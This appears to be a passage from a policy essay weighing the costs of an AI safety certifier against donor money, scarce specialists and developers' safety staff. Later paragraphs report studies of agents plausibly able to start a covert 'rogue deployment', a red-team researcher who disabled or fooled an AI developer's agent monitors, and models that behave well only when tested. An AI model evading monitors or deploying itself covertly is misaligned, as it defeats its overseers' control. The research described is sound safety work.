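How hard it is for the certifier to break even depends partly on how much safety work the developers do. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* cites a count from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, of roughly 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. At $1 million each, Thomas's estimate for a good AI engineer, they would cost $373 million a year. If a dollar of their work does as much good as a dollar of outside research, the certifier breaks even by making their work about 3% more effective in the first case and 21% in the second.

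An improvement of 3% seems achievable, since finding one gap, such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractors' chats, might be enough. An improvement of 21% would be hard to achieve, given that outside auditors made no detectable difference to chemical plants' emissions. Nobody knows what share of an AI certifier's money and people would be taken from safety research, and the share probably differs between donors' money, specialists and the developers' own safety staff.

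### Donors' money

Donations to AI safety have grown so fast that last year's figures are already misleading. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million, for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is larger than the hypothetical certifier's yearly budget.

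Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though many are best guesses and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. A $100 million certifier funded entirely by donors would have used about 18% of the 2025 total, or about 5% of the 2026 total.

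Existing outside evaluators are much smaller than the imaginary certifier. Kahn reported in January 2026 that AVERI, Brundage's think tank, had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile of METR, puts its 2025 spending at $8.2 million and its revenue at $13.6 million. The imaginary certifier would spend 12 times as much as METR did that year.

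These groups already draw on the same donors as safety research. Coefficient Giving helps fund AVERI. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier developers. Tallinn evidently thinks some inspection is worth more than the research the same money could fund.

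Evaluators that refuse developers' money are more independent, but they compete more directly with research for donations. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It also turns down donations from frontier companies' employees. It depends mostly on philanthropy, with a little income from a contract with the European AI Office. A certifier that copied METR's rules would displace more research than one that charged fees, unless it found donors who don't usually fund AI safety. METR has had some success at this. One reader of its fundraising appeal pointed to a grant from the Audacious Project, which is outside the field.

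Donors may soon have more money than they can spend well. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models large-scale giving by Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation. In its main scenario, yearly funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, and its capacity doesn't catch up with funding until 2033. PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. The early figures also look too low even for a narrow definition of safety, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion this year. But if anything like this scenario happens, spending $100 million on a certifier would take very little from research, because much of the money would otherwise go unspent.

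### Scarce specialists

Coefficient Giving writes that "there are more promising projects than there are people to work on them". As a funder trying to recruit founders, it has a reason to say this, but the available figures support the claim.

According to a count from September 2025, about 600 people worked full-time at technical AI safety organisations and about 500 more worked in policy, advocacy and other non-technical roles. The total in 2022 was about 400. The 2025 count is probably too low, because it leaves out many academics, and an employee of one research centre thought it had 18 people rather than the ten listed. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026.

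If each engineer costs $1 million, the certifier could hire at most 100. If 80 of them came from technical safety organisations, those organisations would lose about 13% of their staff. The certifier could therefore have a large effect on safety research even if a new tax covered its whole budget and no donor cut a grant.

How much a certifier would take from safety research depends largely on whom it hires. According to an April 2026 review of hiring in the field, 2,000 to 2,500 people will probably finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, and many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But the field is short of senior researchers who can work without supervision and teach others. A certifier might add to the supply of safety experts if it trained rejected applicants. If it hired 20 senior researchers instead, the field would lose their research, and the juniors they would have taught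 could be held back too.

Some recruits would come from AI companies instead. In *elizabethbarnes’s quick takes*, a fundraising appeal for METR, elizabethbarnes writes that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, and that recruitment depends partly on money because those developers pay well. Hiring an auditor who would otherwise have made models more capable takes no one from safety research. Kahn notes that AI companies also often lure away people with the skills to audit them.

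The certifier can also use fewer AI safety experts. Brundage told Kahn that an audit team could combine people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity testing firm, a safety non-profit and a university. An accountant can check whether dates in a test log match the release date, and a security tester can check who can copy the model weights. If only three people in each team of ten must be AI safety experts, a certifier with 100 auditors needs 30 experts. Brundage and colleagues would also let people who recently left a frontier developer work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, so that strict conflict-of-interest rules don't make the shortage worse. These subcontractors should not lead the audit.

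### The developers' own safety teams

Developers would also have to find documents, explain systems and answer questions. Nobody seems to have published how many hours a full safety audit of a frontier developer takes, or what it costs.

The closest estimate is for the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Rinehart (2025) estimates in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that complying would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, the work of between half and one and a half full-time employees, and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Rinehart got these numbers by asking several language models to read the bill, which lawmakers later amended. Rinehart opposed the bill and suspects that official estimates of compliance costs are too low. Even the highest figure is small for a company with 200 safety staff, about the number Olson counts at OpenAI.

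A thorough audit would presumably take longer. If it occupied 20 of those 200 people for six weeks, it would use a little over 1% of the team's working year. The bigger problem is that only three or four people may understand the monitoring system, and they are busiest just before a release. An auditor who arrives then could delay the tests the certificate is supposed to encourage. The certifier should therefore do the slow-moving parts of the audit between releases and let lawyers and compliance staff handle the records.

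Thomas's design would take more of the safety staff's time. Besides the safety officers' committee work, he wants member companies to lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. If the four companies in Olson's count each lent five safety staff full-time, they would give up about 5% of their combined safety staff. Some of that work would be well worthwhile, because people who know how tests fail write better rules.

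Certification could also save time if one audit served several purposes. Illinois will require annual audits by an auditor who is competent in frontier model safety, has no financial interest in the developer and receives the same pay whatever the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Insurers, big customers and other states may want audits too. If they all accepted the same certificate, a developer's staff wouldn't have to answer the same questions for each of them.

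### Ways to reduce the loss

Fees or a levy could bring in money that would never have gone to safety research. In a small precedent, New York's amended RAISE Act makes large frontier developers share the cost of running its disclosure rules, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Thomas's levy on computing could raise much more. If companies sold $200 billion of computing a year (an invented figure), a levy of 0.05% would raise $100 million, enough to pay for the whole body.

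A certification fee is more likely than a levy on companies that sell computing to come out of a developer's safety budget. If a safety team has a $100 million budget and the company tells it to pay an auditor $15 million, the team may cancel some experiments. A levy avoids this because customers pay a little more for all their computing, including what they use to make models more capable. But neither immediately adds safety specialists, and a well-funded certifier could bid up their pay until smaller research groups couldn't afford them.

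Some of the certifier's spending would also produce research. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for example, covers a study of four developers early this year. The assessors concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

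A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This is useful evidence that Anthropic should monitor its agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. An academic without inside access couldn't have run this experiment, even with a very large grant.

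If $30 million of the certifier's work were as valuable as the research it replaced, the loss in the 80% case would fall to $50 million, and developers' safety work would need to improve by 13% instead of 21%. But an auditor who checks the same 50 clauses every year will probably learn much less than METR, which was free to look for something new. A certifier should therefore set aside part of each audit for open-ended investigation and publish what it finds.

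AI could do much of the routine checking. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures where feasible, and suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for the auditors to see. Anthropic used Claude to review millions of transcripts in its search for security incidents, which people could not realistically have done by hand. People would still need to interview staff, judge safety cases and check the AI's work, especially if the certifier used a developer's own model to inspect that developer. Automation also makes researchers more productive, so each senior researcher who leaves the laboratory could mean more lost research in future, even if the certifier needs fewer of them.

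### Handing out research money

Worley also hoped the industry body would increase funding for safety research. It could collect money from companies and donors and pass it on to good projects.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing industry group, has tried something similar. Its *AI Safety Fund* started in October 2023 and has had a little over $10 million in total. The Forum's four founding companies contributed, along with Jaan Tallinn and three foundations. One of those foundations, Schmidt Sciences, also funds AI safety research separately, so at least some of the money might have reached researchers without the fund.

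The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the second, it chose 11 groups from more than 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. For example, Apollo Research got money to build monitors that catch scheming AI agents, and SecureBio got money to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. These look like sensible grants. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. The fund has had about 3% in total of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone, so it is weak evidence that an industry body would bring in much new money.

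The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is evidence of how a funder can steer research. *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* reports that the fund approached the first recipients itself and limited grants to work on versions of frontier models that companies had already deployed. The rule is practical because outsiders can test such models without special access. But it excludes purely theoretical work on alignment and studies of unreleased models, even though METR's warning about rogue deployments concerned agents inside the companies. An independent organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund. The Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the companies' own association now manages the money.

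A certifier that also awarded grants would have even more influence, because it would decide which tests counted towards a certificate. Researchers might avoid proposing a study that could show its favoured test to be useless. Auditors would face a similar conflict. Apollo received its grant from a fund that OpenAI helped to pay for, and is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Nothing suggests that the grant has affected Apollo's findings, but a certifier that funded its own auditors' research would create such ties routinely.

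Good grantmakers are scarce too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from May 2026, says Coefficient Giving had to extend its deadline because too few people applied. The field also needs a clearing-house less than it did in 2018. On Lightcone Commons, a platform announced in July 2026, several donors consider a shared pool of applications with advice from part-time evaluators. Manifund reports that it expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round without certifying anybody.

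A certifier could still help research by publishing a list of claims its auditors can't yet check, such as whether a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Independent funders could then decide which of those problems to pay researchers to work on. Because the certifier wouldn't control the grants, researchers could criticise its methods without risking their funding.
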